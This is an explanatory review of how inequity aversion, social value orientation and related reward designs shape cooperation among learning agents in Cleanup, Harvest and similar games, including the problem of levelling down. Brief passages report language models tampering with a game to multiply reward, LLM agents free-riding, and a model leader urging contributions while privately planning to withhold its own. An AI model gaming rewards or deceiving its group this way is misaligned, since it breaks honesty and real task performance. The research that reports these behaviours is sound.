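Eight years after the original experiment, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained inequity-averse agents again with a newer learning algorithm. They compared them with selfish agents, with purely benevolent ones that gain whenever the others do, and with an inequity-averse variant of their own. These are the average returns per episode for five agents in Cleanup:

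| Agents | Group total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity-averse, as in 2018 | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
| Benevolent | 1,530 | 0 |

Agents trained with the original method still do far better than selfish agents. Benevolent agents produce the most, but they split into eaters and cleaners, and the poorest cleaner gets nothing.

The retest also exposed a weakness in the guilt penalty. An agent can reduce its guilt either by helping others eat or by not eating. When Mohamed and colleagues made the penalty strong, the agents stopped eating and the group harvested nothing. They attribute this to the trace, which counts only past rewards, so an agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that has been cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Their look-ahead variant adds an estimate of what each agent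 is about to earn and does not need the others' true rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what happens to it, then uses the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it sees happening to them.

The improvement depends on seeing the whole map. When agents had only a 15-by-15 window, as in the 2018 experiment, those using the look-ahead variant earned nothing in Cleanup without memory, and adding memory restored only part of their performance. Their estimates of others' rewards remained accurate, but the look-ahead failed because each agent judged others' prospects from a different part of the map and so reacted to gaps that didn't exist.

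In a seven-player version of Harvest, the 2018 method did much worse than selfish training. Selfish agents earned 211 between them, while inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935, a loss that only the fining beam can produce. The 95% interval is ±4,576, so the average does not describe a typical run. A mean and interval of these sizes would result if one run out of eight had collapsed into mass firing, at about −15,500, while the other seven earned almost nothing. The researchers had chosen the penalty weights on separate practice runs, so a setting that looked acceptable there could still lead to mass firing. Hughes and colleagues had found that one envious agent could police four others, but here all seven agents had the penalty, and each had up to six others to envy.

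Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, found much weaker benefits with two players. In ordinary Cleanup, both inequity-averse agents learned to clean in only 3 of 10 runs. In the other 7, one agent cleaned while the other ate apples. The inequity penalty mostly led the free-rider to leave some apples for its partner. In a single training run of Harvest, inequity-averse agents earned less than selfish ones.

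Their alternative uses expected future returns, and combines an agent's own return R₁ with its partner's return R₂ in one formula:

u = (a R₁^ρ + (1 − a) R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This utility is a weighted average when ρ is 1, and lower values of ρ favour equal outcomes. With equal weights and ρ = ½, returns of 9 and 1 give a utility of 4, while 5 and 5 give 5. With this utility, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs, and in 9 of 10 when the cleaning beam failed half the time. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt utility, u always falls when the partner's return falls, as long as returns are positive, so an agent never gains by making someone else poorer.

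In all these experiments, every agent receives the same reward for an apple. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) instead used a version of Harvest in which five agents received 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5. Under the inequity penalty, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. An agent that receives 0.5 per apple falls behind even when all agents behave identically, and the formula penalizes that gap as if another agent had cheated.

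The remedy is to rescale each agent's trace by its own highest and lowest values so far, then compare the results. An agent then counts as ahead of another if its trace is higher relative to its own past range. When this change was combined with weights set for each type of agent and information passed between neighbours, both groups harvested actively and attacked each other less. However, the agents are no longer penalised for the underlying inequality in reward, which a designer may or may not want.

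### Setting the strength of guilt from human data

Designers usually choose α and β by trying many values and keeping the ones that work. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead tried to measure the strength of guilt in people. They used data from 40 people who had chosen between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for both themselves and a partner, and had rated their happiness during the task. The guilt weight, 1.118, is how much more a participant's happiness dropped after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice.

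They then trained two agents on a similar task. This guilt works differently from the Fehr–Schmidt kind, because it depends on responsibility and takes no account of who is ahead. The agent that chooses the lottery loses

w · max(0, expected value − partner's payoff)

| Guilt weight w | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 |
| People | 0.484 |

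The calibrated agents come closest to people, but this only weakly supports the calibration. The standard error of the weight is 7.39, more than six times the estimate, and the p-value is 0.44, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with guilt several times the estimate. The units also don't match. The regression measures points of happiness per bad outcome, whereas w in the game multiplies points of money lost, and there is no set way to convert one to the other.

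The difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 is also small in practice. Lottery prizes are typically about 15 points above or below the average, and the partner loses half the time, so the chooser loses about 7.5 points per gamble with a weight of 1 and about 8.4 with a weight of 1.118. Mehta and Shah trained each version once, from a single random seed, so it is unclear how much of the difference in behaviour is due to chance. They present the weight as a starting assumption rather than a confirmed effect.

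The task also does not test cooperation, because a lottery with a high expected value benefits the partner too, on average. The study's measure of social welfare fell from 22.7 without guilt to 18.4 with the calibrated weight, so making agents resemble people can be a different goal from making a group better off.

### Language models in the same games

Some recent work uses fairness measures in these games without putting them in the reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write a program to control all ten agents in Cleanup, then revise it three times using feedback on its performance. In some runs, the feedback included only the average reward. Other runs added measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, but still instructed the models to maximise reward per agent.

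The extra measures helped. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the group's reward per step rose from 1.79 to 2.75 and equality improved. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reward rose from 1.14 to 1.37. There were only three independent runs of each kind, and the ranges overlap. Gallego attributes the gain to the ambiguity of a poor score in Cleanup, which can mean too few cleaners or too many. Low sustainability indicates too few cleaners and low equality indicates too many, so the model can adjust in the right direction. The additional measures made little difference in Gathering, where a low score is less ambiguous. As with the delayed penalties of 2018, information about fairness seems to help by showing which behaviour caused a bad result.

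These programs do not show that selfish agents would cooperate, because every agent runs the same code and none can free-ride on the others by switching policies. A follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), describes cooperation here as the product of joint optimisation rather than an equilibrium among self-interested players. The social measures don't guard against cheating either. When Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the set-up, it found five ways to tamper with the game, some of which multiplied the reward by up to 59 while also improving the social measures.

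Language models that act in their own interest still face the original dilemma. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier models in open-ended versions of both games, and none fully resolved either one. In the Cleanup version, agents cleaned actively at first, then free-rode more with each trial, leaving the work to fewer and fewer others. One agent wrote in its notes that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". The agents saw only their own apple rewards, which may have led them to overlook how much their harvest depended on cleaning.

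## Populations of agents with different social value orientations

People in the same group differ in how much they care about others' outcomes, and research on human cooperation suggests that groups benefit from these differences. McKee, Gemp and colleagues tested this idea on learning agents (*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). They gave each agent a social value orientation (SVO), a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others, and trained populations with uniform or mixed targets. Uniformly altruistic populations earned a high total reward, but a minority of their agents received most of it.

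### A target angle

The experiment describes the division of reward with a single number, the reward angle. If agent i has reward rᵢ and the other agents average r̄₋ᵢ, the angle is

θ(R) = atan(r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ)

It is 0° when the agent has everything, 45° when it has as much as the others' average, and 90° when it has nothing and they have something. The agent trains on its own reward minus a penalty for missing its target:

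Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ_SVO − θ(R)|

As in the experiments on inequity aversion, an agent's angle depends on fading traces of past rewards, so one apple affects it for many steps. Suppose an agent's trace is 3 and the other four agents' traces are 1, 4, 5 and 6, which average 4. The agent's angle is atan(4/3), or 53.1°. If its target is 75°, the difference is 21.9°, or 0.38 radians. With w = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.38 ≈ 0.08, so a step on which the agent eats an apple gives a reward of 0.92 instead of 1.

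Psychologists draw social value orientations as a ring, with the agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and others' reward on the vertical. An individualist is at 0°, a prosocial person at 45° and an altruist at 90°. Below 0°, others' reward counts negatively. A competitive person, around −45°, values a lead over others, and a sadistic person, at −90°, values only others' losses. On the left half of the ring, people seek losses for themselves. McKee and colleagues used only the range from 0° to 90°, which best matched earlier work on sharing reward, so their results don't show how a few spiteful agents would affect a population.

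### Thirty agents, five at a time

Each population had 30 agents. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and included five agents chosen at random, so an agent played with many different groups during training. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches.

For each game, the researchers trained 12 homogeneous populations, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 heterogeneous populations, drawing the agents' targets from normal distributions with five means and four standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°. They trained four populations for each combination of mean and standard deviation. The penalty weight w was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, the values that had given altruistic populations the highest total return in trial runs. Populations with other targets might have done better with other weights.

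| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
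| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything. It means little for populations that earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The returns appear to be totals over all 30 agents, since dividing them by 30 gives numbers close to the paper's median returns. They therefore aren't comparable with the five-agent totals from Mohamed and colleagues' retest.

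In HarvestPatch, altruists earned over two and a half times as much in total as selfish agents, but their rewards were far less equal. Mixed populations with a mean orientation of 75° earned a quarter less than the altruists, but much more equally. In Cleanup, these mixed populations did better than the altruists on both total reward and equality.

Selfish agents fired the punishment beam so often early in training that their returns were negative. They soon learned to stop even without prosocial shaping, but didn't learn to spare the last apples in a patch or keep the river clean.

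### How altruists split into workers and receivers

An equality score of 0.29 is roughly what we would see if nine of the 30 agents split all the reward equally and the other 21 earned nothing. McKee and colleagues describe a similar division, in which most agents do the prosocial work and a few collect the reward, and compare it to the lazy agent problem.

The formula helps explain why the division lasts. If only one agent in a group of five altruists eats, each of the other four has an angle of 90° and incurs no penalty. If one of those four ate an apple, its angle would drop and recover only as the trace of its reward faded. With w = 0.2, a trace that fades by 5% a step and an average trace of 1 among the others, the penalties would total about 3.7, while the apple is worth only 1.

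The agent that eats has an angle of 0° and receives the full penalty at every step. Eating less wouldn't reduce the penalty, because its angle stays at 0° however small its reward is, as long as the others have nothing. Another apple therefore adds 1 to its utility without increasing the penalty. Utility falls for a worker that starts eating and for a receiver that stops.

Agents kept these roles regardless of which agents they met. If nine of 30 agents were receivers, about one in seven random groups would have no receivers, so the work done in those groups would benefit nobody. McKee and colleagues see this specialisation as a failure to learn general policies, and recommend looking at median as well as total return.

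### Why 45° barely helped in Cleanup

An agent with a target of 45° incurs no penalty when it earns as much as the others, whether that is 100 apples each or one. The penalty therefore gives nobody a reason to clean in a group where everyone earns almost nothing. If one agent cleans while the others eat, its angle rises towards 90° and it is penalized as heavily as an agent that has taken everything. A 45° target thus acts like envy and guilt combined, and Hughes and colleagues had found that only guilt helped in Cleanup. An altruistic agent, whose target is 90°, incurs no penalty when it cleans while others eat.

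In HarvestPatch, agents earn some reward even without cooperating. The 45° populations earned 13% more than the selfish ones, a difference smaller than the typical variation between selfish populations.

### How much diversity contributed

An agent with a target of 75° is not penalised when the others' average reward is 3.7 times its own. For a target of 60°, the ratio is 1.7. Agents with these targets can eat some apples and still have a reason to clean. In a mixed population, agents with lower targets can also eat more than the rest without being penalised.

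McKee and colleagues attribute the better results to diversity. Across all populations, the median return was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, both in HarvestPatch (27.8 versus 15.8) and in Cleanup (14.4 versus 4.2). But they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the altruists in their average target as well as its spread.

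Mixed and homogeneous populations share only one average target, 45°, where the mixed populations did slightly better, but by less than the variation among them. Among mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a higher median return in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup. There is stronger evidence for the benefit of a high target short of pure altruism than for the benefit of diversity itself.

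Agents with different targets behaved differently within a population. The researchers examined one successful population per game, with a mean target of 75°, over 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from one another. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and set off for the river while they could still see apples. However, agents tended to take a somewhat larger share than their targets specified.

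### From a target to a weighted sum

Two years later, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a projection:

Uᵢ = rᵢ cos θ + r̄₋ᵢ sin θ

Here θ is the agent's SVO. The two rewards are the coordinates of a point, and the utility is how far that point lies along a line drawn at angle θ. The formulas give quite different results even for the same 45° agent:

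| Own reward, others' average | Penalty formula, w = 0.2 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 10, 10 | 10 | 14.14 |
| 10, 0 | 9.84 | 7.07 |
| 0, 10 | −0.16 | 7.07 |

An agent at 45° gains under the projection whenever the others earn more, but under the penalty formula it gains from their reward only if that brings the division closer to its target. Equal division earns no bonus under the projection, however, so this agent values rewards of 10 and 0 as much as 5 and 5.

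The two formulas also differ at the extremes. A 0° agent is selfish under the projection, but under the penalty formula it loses a little utility whenever others earn anything, so it can gain by lowering their reward. At 90°, the projection removes the agent's own reward entirely, while the penalty formula keeps it, which gives some altruists a reason to become receivers.

Projection also makes it easier to find the orientation that removes a dilemma. Dividing the formula by cos θ gives the agent's own reward plus tan θ times the others' average reward, so tan θ is the weight on the others' rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, cooperation became the better choice once this weight exceeded one third, which corresponds to an angle of 18.4°.

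Demir and colleagues point out that the penalty formula also has trouble with negative rewards. It gives the same angle, −45°, to an agent that gains 10 while the others lose 10 and to one that loses 10 while the others gain 10. With a 60° orientation, the projection distinguishes these outcomes, giving them values of −3.7 and 3.7. Demir and colleagues keep the penalty but avoid this problem because their rescaled traces are never negative.

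McKee, Bai and Fiske tested the projection in Coins, a game for two players of different colours. A player gets a reward of 1 for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour gives the other player −2. For an agent at angle θ, the projected reward for taking such a coin is cos θ − 2 sin θ, which is positive only when θ is below 26.6°. Agents at 0° took every coin they could, and their combined return stayed around zero because about half the coins gave the other player −2. Agents at 45° learned more slowly but avoided most of the other player's coins.

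The researchers then had 501 people play with these agents. People rated the 45° agents as much warmer and generally preferred them as partners. Some people also exploited them, and one described an agent as "easy to pick on". The agents had trained only in self-play, so those at 45° had little practice with partners who took advantage of them.

### Training against a mixed population

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) included angles slightly below 0° in the projection. An agent at −15° weights its own reward by 0.97 and the others' average reward by −0.26, so it would give up 1 point of its own reward to lower that average by about 3.7.

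In one game used by Madhushani and colleagues, five agents eat mushrooms of four colours. Red mushrooms reward only the eater, green ones reward everyone, and blue ones reward everyone except the eater. Eating an orange mushroom reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and destroys each red mushroom with a probability of one quarter. Agents with high angles ate more green and blue mushrooms. Those with low or negative angles ate red ones and even some orange ones, which Madhushani and colleagues call spiteful. Even an agent at −15° gains nothing immediately from eating an orange mushroom, because the others are harmed only later, when there are fewer red mushrooms to eat. The result suggests that a mild competitive weight can produce a harm-seeking strategy, but it comes from three training runs, and Madhushani and colleagues describe low and negative angles together.

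The researchers also tested whether training with varied partners would make a selfish agent better at dealing with unfamiliar ones. They trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, froze their policies, and then trained a new selfish agent against them. In a version of Stag Hunt, where cooperating pays best if the partner also cooperates, the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and mostly defect against defectors. In Chicken, it tended to give way to aggressive partners and exploit cooperative ones.

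The selfish agent always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this version, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. In a single round, a projected agent does better by cooperating whatever its partner does if its angle is above 33.7°, and better by defecting if its angle is below 14°. All four frozen agents had angles outside the range between these two values, and each learned a policy that didn't depend on its partner's. A selfish agent loses nothing by defecting against such partners. To give it a reason to cooperate, some partners would have to make their cooperation conditional on its behavior, as tit-for-tat does.

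Training against the mixed population made only a small difference to how well agents did with unfamiliar partners. On a scale where 1 is the best agent's score in each test, agents trained this way scored 0.876 in Stag Hunt, compared with 0.856 for those trained against selfish agents. They scored lower than those agents in Chicken (0.696 vs. 0.745) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.738 vs. 0.777).

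### SVO in training since 2025

Mohamed and colleagues included SVO in their 2026 comparison by adding a weighted sum, similar to the projection, to each agent's own reward. In Escape Room, one of their games, at least three of the five agents must pull a lever at the same time, each losing 1 reward, before any others can leave and receive 10. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever, but SVO agents did when they could see everyone's rewards and the social term had a large weight. With a smaller weight and estimated rewards, SVO agents reached about half the best possible total.

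Whenever a group escaped, though, the same agents lost reward by pulling the lever in every episode. SVO agents in Cleanup also split into eaters and cleaners when the social term was part of the reward. Both results are consistent with a weighted sum of rewards, which reflects the total but not how evenly the agents share it. Using the estimates to adjust policy updates instead of the reward reduced the split in Cleanup and raised the lowest return among SVO agents to 84, although the two agents with the lowest returns still did most of the cleaning.

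### Language models given an orientation

Researchers have also given language models an SVO by describing it in the prompt. This does not change the model's reward or weights, so researchers can change the orientation immediately by using a different prompt.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had five copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash play Port of Mars, a game about settlers who must maintain a shared base while collecting points for themselves. If the base fails, everyone loses. The players had social value orientation angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. On average, the −15° player spent 3 blocks of time a round on the base and finished with 10 points, while the 60° player spent 7 and finished with 4. The base survived in 81% of games. It tended to fail when the high-angle players invested less, so the competitive −15°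 player's points depended on those players' investment.

Unexpectedly, groups with a named leader survived less often when that leader had a high (prosocial) angle. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that competitive leaders urged others to contribute while holding back themselves, whereas prosocial leaders were already contributing nearly all they could. In one game, a leader with an angle of −15° told the group that "the Port's health comes first", then privately planned to contribute as little as possible.

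Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, compared eight language models with people in the Centipede Game. Two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and keep 75% of a pot or pass and let the pot grow. The researchers gave the models SVO profiles based on 56 patterns of human answers and weighted the results by how common each pattern was. Higher SVO angles generally made a model less likely to end the game. The profiles reduced the average gap between the models' choices and people's by 25% in a version where both players got nothing if neither ended the game, and by 36% in a version where they split the pot evenly instead. In the first version, though, only two models came closer to human behaviour than a player choosing at random.

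Models given no profile mostly score as prosocial on SVO questionnaires, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). But Saponara and colleagues found that a model's own score did not predict how it played the Centipede Game. Reversing the order of the answers also changed the scores. GPT-5.4 moved from self-interested to prosocial when asked to predict a participant's choices instead of making its own.

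## Levelling down: inequity aversion satisfied by destroying others' payoffs

The fines in Harvest narrowed the gap between agents, but they also protected the orchard, so it is unclear from that game whether envious agents would harm others when the harm has no such benefit. Hughes and colleagues also built three small games with no orchard to protect. In each game, two agents in separate rooms collect apples worth 1 each and can affect each other only by pressing a button.

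In Take apples, the left room starts with twice as many apples as the right, and the right agent has a button that removes every apple the left agent hasn't collected. Give apples has the same unequal start, but the left agent has the button, which adds apples to the right room and takes none from the left. In Dictate apples, all the apples start in the left room, and the left agent has a button that moves its uneaten apples to the right room.

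Pressing a button never earns an agent an apple, and selfish agents did not press the buttons. Agents with the guilt penalty pressed them in Give apples and in Dictate apples, where pressing could only lower their own extrinsic reward. Agents with the envy penalty pressed them in Take apples.

If the left room in Take apples holds 20 apples and the right room 10, the right agent can wait until the left has eaten 10 and then press its button. Both finish with 10, and the total falls from 30 to 20. An agent that starts Dictate apples with 20 can eat 10 and send over the rest, which leaves the total at 20. In Give apples, adding 10 apples to the right room raises the total from 30 to 40. The inequity penalty ends at zero in all three, so whether an agent reaches equality by generosity or by destruction depends on which button it has. Philosophers call the destructive route levelling down, which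 takes from those with more without benefiting those with less.

### When destruction pays

Suppose an agent can pay c to remove h from a rival that is ahead of it by more than h. Let k be the number of agents ahead of it once it has paid, including the rival. Paying puts the agent c further behind each of those k agents, while the harm brings the rival h closer. The sum of their leads therefore changes by kc − h. Leaving guilt aside, and assuming none of the k started out behind, the agent's utility changes by

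−c + α(h − kc)/(N − 1)

If h is larger than kc, destruction pays whenever

α > c(N − 1)/(h − kc)

Suppose five agents have α = 5, and one has a payoff of 100 while the other four have 20 each. Each of the four has an envy penalty of 5 × 80/4 = 100, so its utility is −80. One of them then fines the leader once. At the Harvest rates, this takes 1 from its own payoff and 50 from the leader's, leaving them with 19 and 50. The agent now trails the leader by 31 and each of the other three by 1, so its penalty falls to 5 × 34/4 = 42.5 and its utility rises to −23.5.

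The group's total has fallen from 180 to 129, and no agent has more than it had before. In the formula, the rival's loss counts only as a reduction in its lead over the agent, which raises the agent's shaped reward.

A much weaker envy penalty would have had the same effect. Any α above 4/46, or about 0.087, is enough here, and Hughes and colleagues used 5. The threshold is even lower when the penalty applies at every step, because the agent loses 1 for fining only once, while the smaller gap reduces its penalty at each later step. If traces fade by 5% a step and nobody earns anything new, these reductions add up to about 20 times the first one, so any α above roughly 0.004 is enough.

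Weakening fines would help only if they became much less destructive. At α = 5, if all four other agents are ahead after the payment, imposing a fine benefits an agent as long as the fine removes more than 4.8 units of reward for each unit the agent gives up.

### What guilt does instead

Without the envy term, an agent gains nothing by harming a richer one. The guilt penalty depends only on agents with less reward than the agent itself, so it doesn't change when a richer agent loses reward but stays ahead. If the richer agent falls behind, the guilt penalty increases.

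Guilt can still reward waste. If m agents are behind by at least c, throwing away c changes the agent's utility by

−c + βmc/(N − 1)

An agent ahead of everyone gains by discarding some of its own payoff when β is above 1. Fehr and Schmidt ruled that out by assuming that β is below 1 and no larger than α. The step-by-step version needs a stricter limit. With the same 5% fade, the agent gains by discarding surplus once β is above 0.05, the value that Hughes and colleagues used. Mohamed and colleagues trained strongly guilty agents that stopped eating altogether, in effect levelling themselves down.

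### The same fine under other rewards

The example gives quite different results when the agent trains on something else:

| What the agent trains on | Change from one fine |
|---|---|
| Its own reward | −1 |
| Own reward minus envy, α = 5 | +56.5 |
| Collective return | −51 |
| SVO projection at 45° | −9.5 |
| SVO penalty, 45° target, w = 0.2, in radians | −0.97 |
| SVO penalty, 45° target, w = 0.2, in degrees | +0.6 |

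In the last two rows, the reward angle before the fine is 63.4°, because the others average 40 and the agent gets 20. After the fine, they average 27.5 and the agent gets 19, so the angle is 55.4°, about 8° closer to the agent's 45° target. In degrees, this reduces the penalty by 0.2 × 8.1 = 1.6, more than the 1 the agent loses from the fine. In radians, the change is 0.14, which reduces the penalty by only 0.028.

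McKee and colleagues state orientations in degrees, occasionally adding radians, and do not specify which unit the utility uses. Radians seem likelier, since the arctangent function returns them in most programming languages. Even then, the single-step figure understates the incentive. The angle depends on the ratio of the traces, which stays constant as they all fade together, so the agent saves 0.028 at every step until somebody's reward changes. After 36 steps, these savings offset the fine. A 45° target can therefore reward levelling down too, though far more weakly than α = 5 does.

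Collective return and the projection avoid levelling down because both count the rival's reward as a benefit, whereas the penalty formulas use it only for comparison with the agent's own reward.

### People who pay to burn money

Economists have tested whether people do the same. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports the original money-burning experiment, in which 116 people played in groups of four. Each player built up money by betting, and two members of each group, chosen only by alphabetical order, openly received extra. The favoured players finished this stage with about £11 on average, and the others with about £6. Everyone could then anonymously destroy other players' money by paying between 0.02 and 0.25 units of their own for each unit destroyed. At the lowest price, paying 1 unit destroyed 50, the same terms as the fining beam.

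Nobody could gain money by burning other players' money, but 62.5% of the players did so, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. The richest players lost the most. This looks like the behaviour of the envious agents, but two details don't fit the Fehr–Schmidt formula.

One is the response to price. For a player with two richer opponents, the condition above requires α to exceed about 0.06 at the lowest price and 1.5 at the highest, so many people should have stopped burning as the price rose. The amount burned did fall at the highest price, from about 940 units of the experiment's currency to 525, but the share of people who burned anything did not depend on price.

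The source of the money also mattered. Players who received no gifts targeted money that others had been given much more than money that others had won by betting. In the inequity-aversion formula, a gap of 10 has the same effect whether the leader earned it, was lucky or cheated.

Fear also complicates the result, because all four players could burn at once. One favoured player wrote, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players," and so burned them first. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews later experiments that separate these motives. When Zizzo let only one side burn, people burned less and paid more attention to the price, though their burning still tended to reduce inequality. In a game by Abbink and de Haan, a player could pay to disable a partner and wipe out their earnings. Nobody did so when only one player had the option, but the rate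 of destruction was 77.8% when both had it.

A related design, the joy-of-destruction game, gives people equal endowments, so they start with no inequality to envy. In the first such experiment, by Abbink and Sadrieh, players destroyed the other player's money in 8.5% of cases when the victim would know who was responsible. The rate rose to nearly 40% when a random draw might also have destroyed the money, which hid the player's responsibility. In an experiment by Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago, about 11% of participants destroyed a stranger's income even with no risk of being harmed in return. Some apparent levelling down in people may therefore come from fear or spite, and the same difficulty in separating motives makes harm by learning agents hard to interpret.

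Reviews disagree about how much inequality motivates people to destroy others' income. Sanjaya (2023), in *Antisocial behavior in experiments*, covered 46 studies and named inequity reduction and pure spite as the main motives. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants, who destroyed others' income in about 30% of the cases where they could. Karakostas and colleagues were surprised to find little sign that unequal payoffs increased destruction, though people destroyed less often when the procedure for assigning income was fair. They warn that the experiments differ so much that inequality could have an effect the pooled data don't show. Still, together with the evidence on gifts, their result suggests that people respond to how a gap arose, which an agent trained on the formula cannot do.

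### Better in one respect, or better overall?

Philosophers discuss levelling down as an objection to egalitarianism. If inequality is bad in itself, a view Parfit (1991) considered in *Equality or priority*, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when it helps nobody. Most people find this hard to accept. Opponents of egalitarianism were already familiar with the worry, but Parfit named it, as Temkin notes in *Egalitarianism Defended*.

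According to the survey *Prioritarianism* (2014), Temkin himself accepts the implication. An egalitarian can do this and still oppose levelling down, because the loss of welfare counts against it and may well outweigh the gain in equality. The Fehr–Schmidt agent doesn't count that loss against levelling down when it falls on someone richer. Its guilt penalty shrinks when a poorer agent gains, but no term in its formula rises when a richer agent gains, so destroying 50 of a rival's reward is an improvement overall for this agent.

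The survey also describes Christiano's reply that caring about equality in some good only makes sense if more of that good is better than less. On that view, equality at a lower level isn't an improvement even in egalitarian terms. A designer who agreed would need a reward that also rises with the amount each agent has.

Parfit's alternative, the priority view, does this directly. It gives more weight to benefits the worse off the recipient is, but does not count inequality itself as bad. A simple version adds up the square roots of everyone's rewards. In the worked example, this sum falls from 27.9 to 24.8 after the fine, and it falls whenever somebody loses and nobody gains. Persson and Brown have argued that the priority view also faces the levelling-down objection. Even if they are right, an agent maximising the sum of square roots would have no incentive to fine the rival.

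### Rewards that value the total or the worst-off

Economists have a similar alternative to inequity aversion. A model that Charness and Rabin published in 2002 combines self-interest with concern for the group's total payoff and for its lowest payoff. Concern for the lowest payoff alone is called a maximin preference. Because the model also values the total, economists call its social part quasi-maximin:

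W = δ · (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) · (total payoff)

In the worked example, the fine reduces the lowest reward from 20 to 19 and the total from 180 to 129, so W falls at every value of δ.

Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, tested this model against inequity aversion. In one treatment, a person receiving 8 German marks chose what two others would get:

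| Option | Richer person | Chooser | Poorer person | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 5 | 70% |
| B | 13 | 8 | 3 | 26.7% |
| C | 10 | 8 | 1 | 3.3% |

Compared with A, C gives the richer person 6 less and the poorer person 4 less. This lowers the chooser's envy penalty by 3α and raises the guilt penalty by 2β, so with α at least as large as β, the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts C, but only one of 30 people chose it. In another version, the chooser would have received 9 under C and 7 under A, and 23 of 30 still chose A, giving up money to avoid levelling down.

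The participants were students in introductory economics courses. In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004) objected that such students learn in their first semester that efficiency is desirable, and reported a weaker preference for efficiency among people from other fields. In a later version of the paper, Fehr and colleagues attributed the original results only partly to this effect.

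The choosers were also richer than someone else in the group, and being last may feel different. When Engelmann and Strobel gave the chooser the lowest payoff, 60% still picked the option with the largest total, but a third picked the one with the smallest. That option took 6 from the richest person and gave only 2 to the person in the middle. Those who picked it may have disliked inequality or just wanted to be less far behind. The envious agent in the worked example is in a similar position, and the money-burning experiments suggest that many burners were too.

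### What each repair gives up

Removing the envy term, by setting α to zero, removes the incentive to harm agents who are ahead. This is enough in a game like Cleanup, where the benefit came from guilt. In Harvest, most of the benefit came from envy, so removing the term would lose most of the benefit too.

A maximin reward gives every agent the lowest reward in the group. It never rewards levelling down, but it penalises it only when the lowest reward falls. The fine lowers the maximin reward by 1 only because the agent imposing it loses 1 and is among the poorest. A maximin agent that could harm the richest rival without losing any reward itself would be indifferent to doing so. The maximin reward is also hard to learn from, because it doesn't change when anyone but the poorest agent eats an apple.

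Adding the total, as in quasi-maximin, solves both problems but brings back the lazy agent problem. It also permits some destruction to help the poorest. Suppose a transfer takes 6 from a rich agent and delivers only 2 to the poorest, losing 4. With W as the reward, the transfer increases the reward when 2δ exceeds 4(1 − δ), or when δ is above two thirds. Somebody benefits, so this isn't levelling down, but a designer should decide how much loss to tolerate before choosing δ.

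Capping the envy penalty, a seemingly gentler remedy, prevents levelling down only if the cap is very low. Suppose the agent in the worked example can lose at most 40 to envy. Its penalty is then 40 both before and after a fine, so a single fine would only reduce its own payoff by 1, though two in a row might still be worthwhile. But if the rival were only 10 ahead and the rest were level with the agent, the penalty would be 12.5, well below the cap, and a fine would cut it to 3.75. The cap therefore discourages fining a rival who is far ahead, but not one who is slightly ahead.

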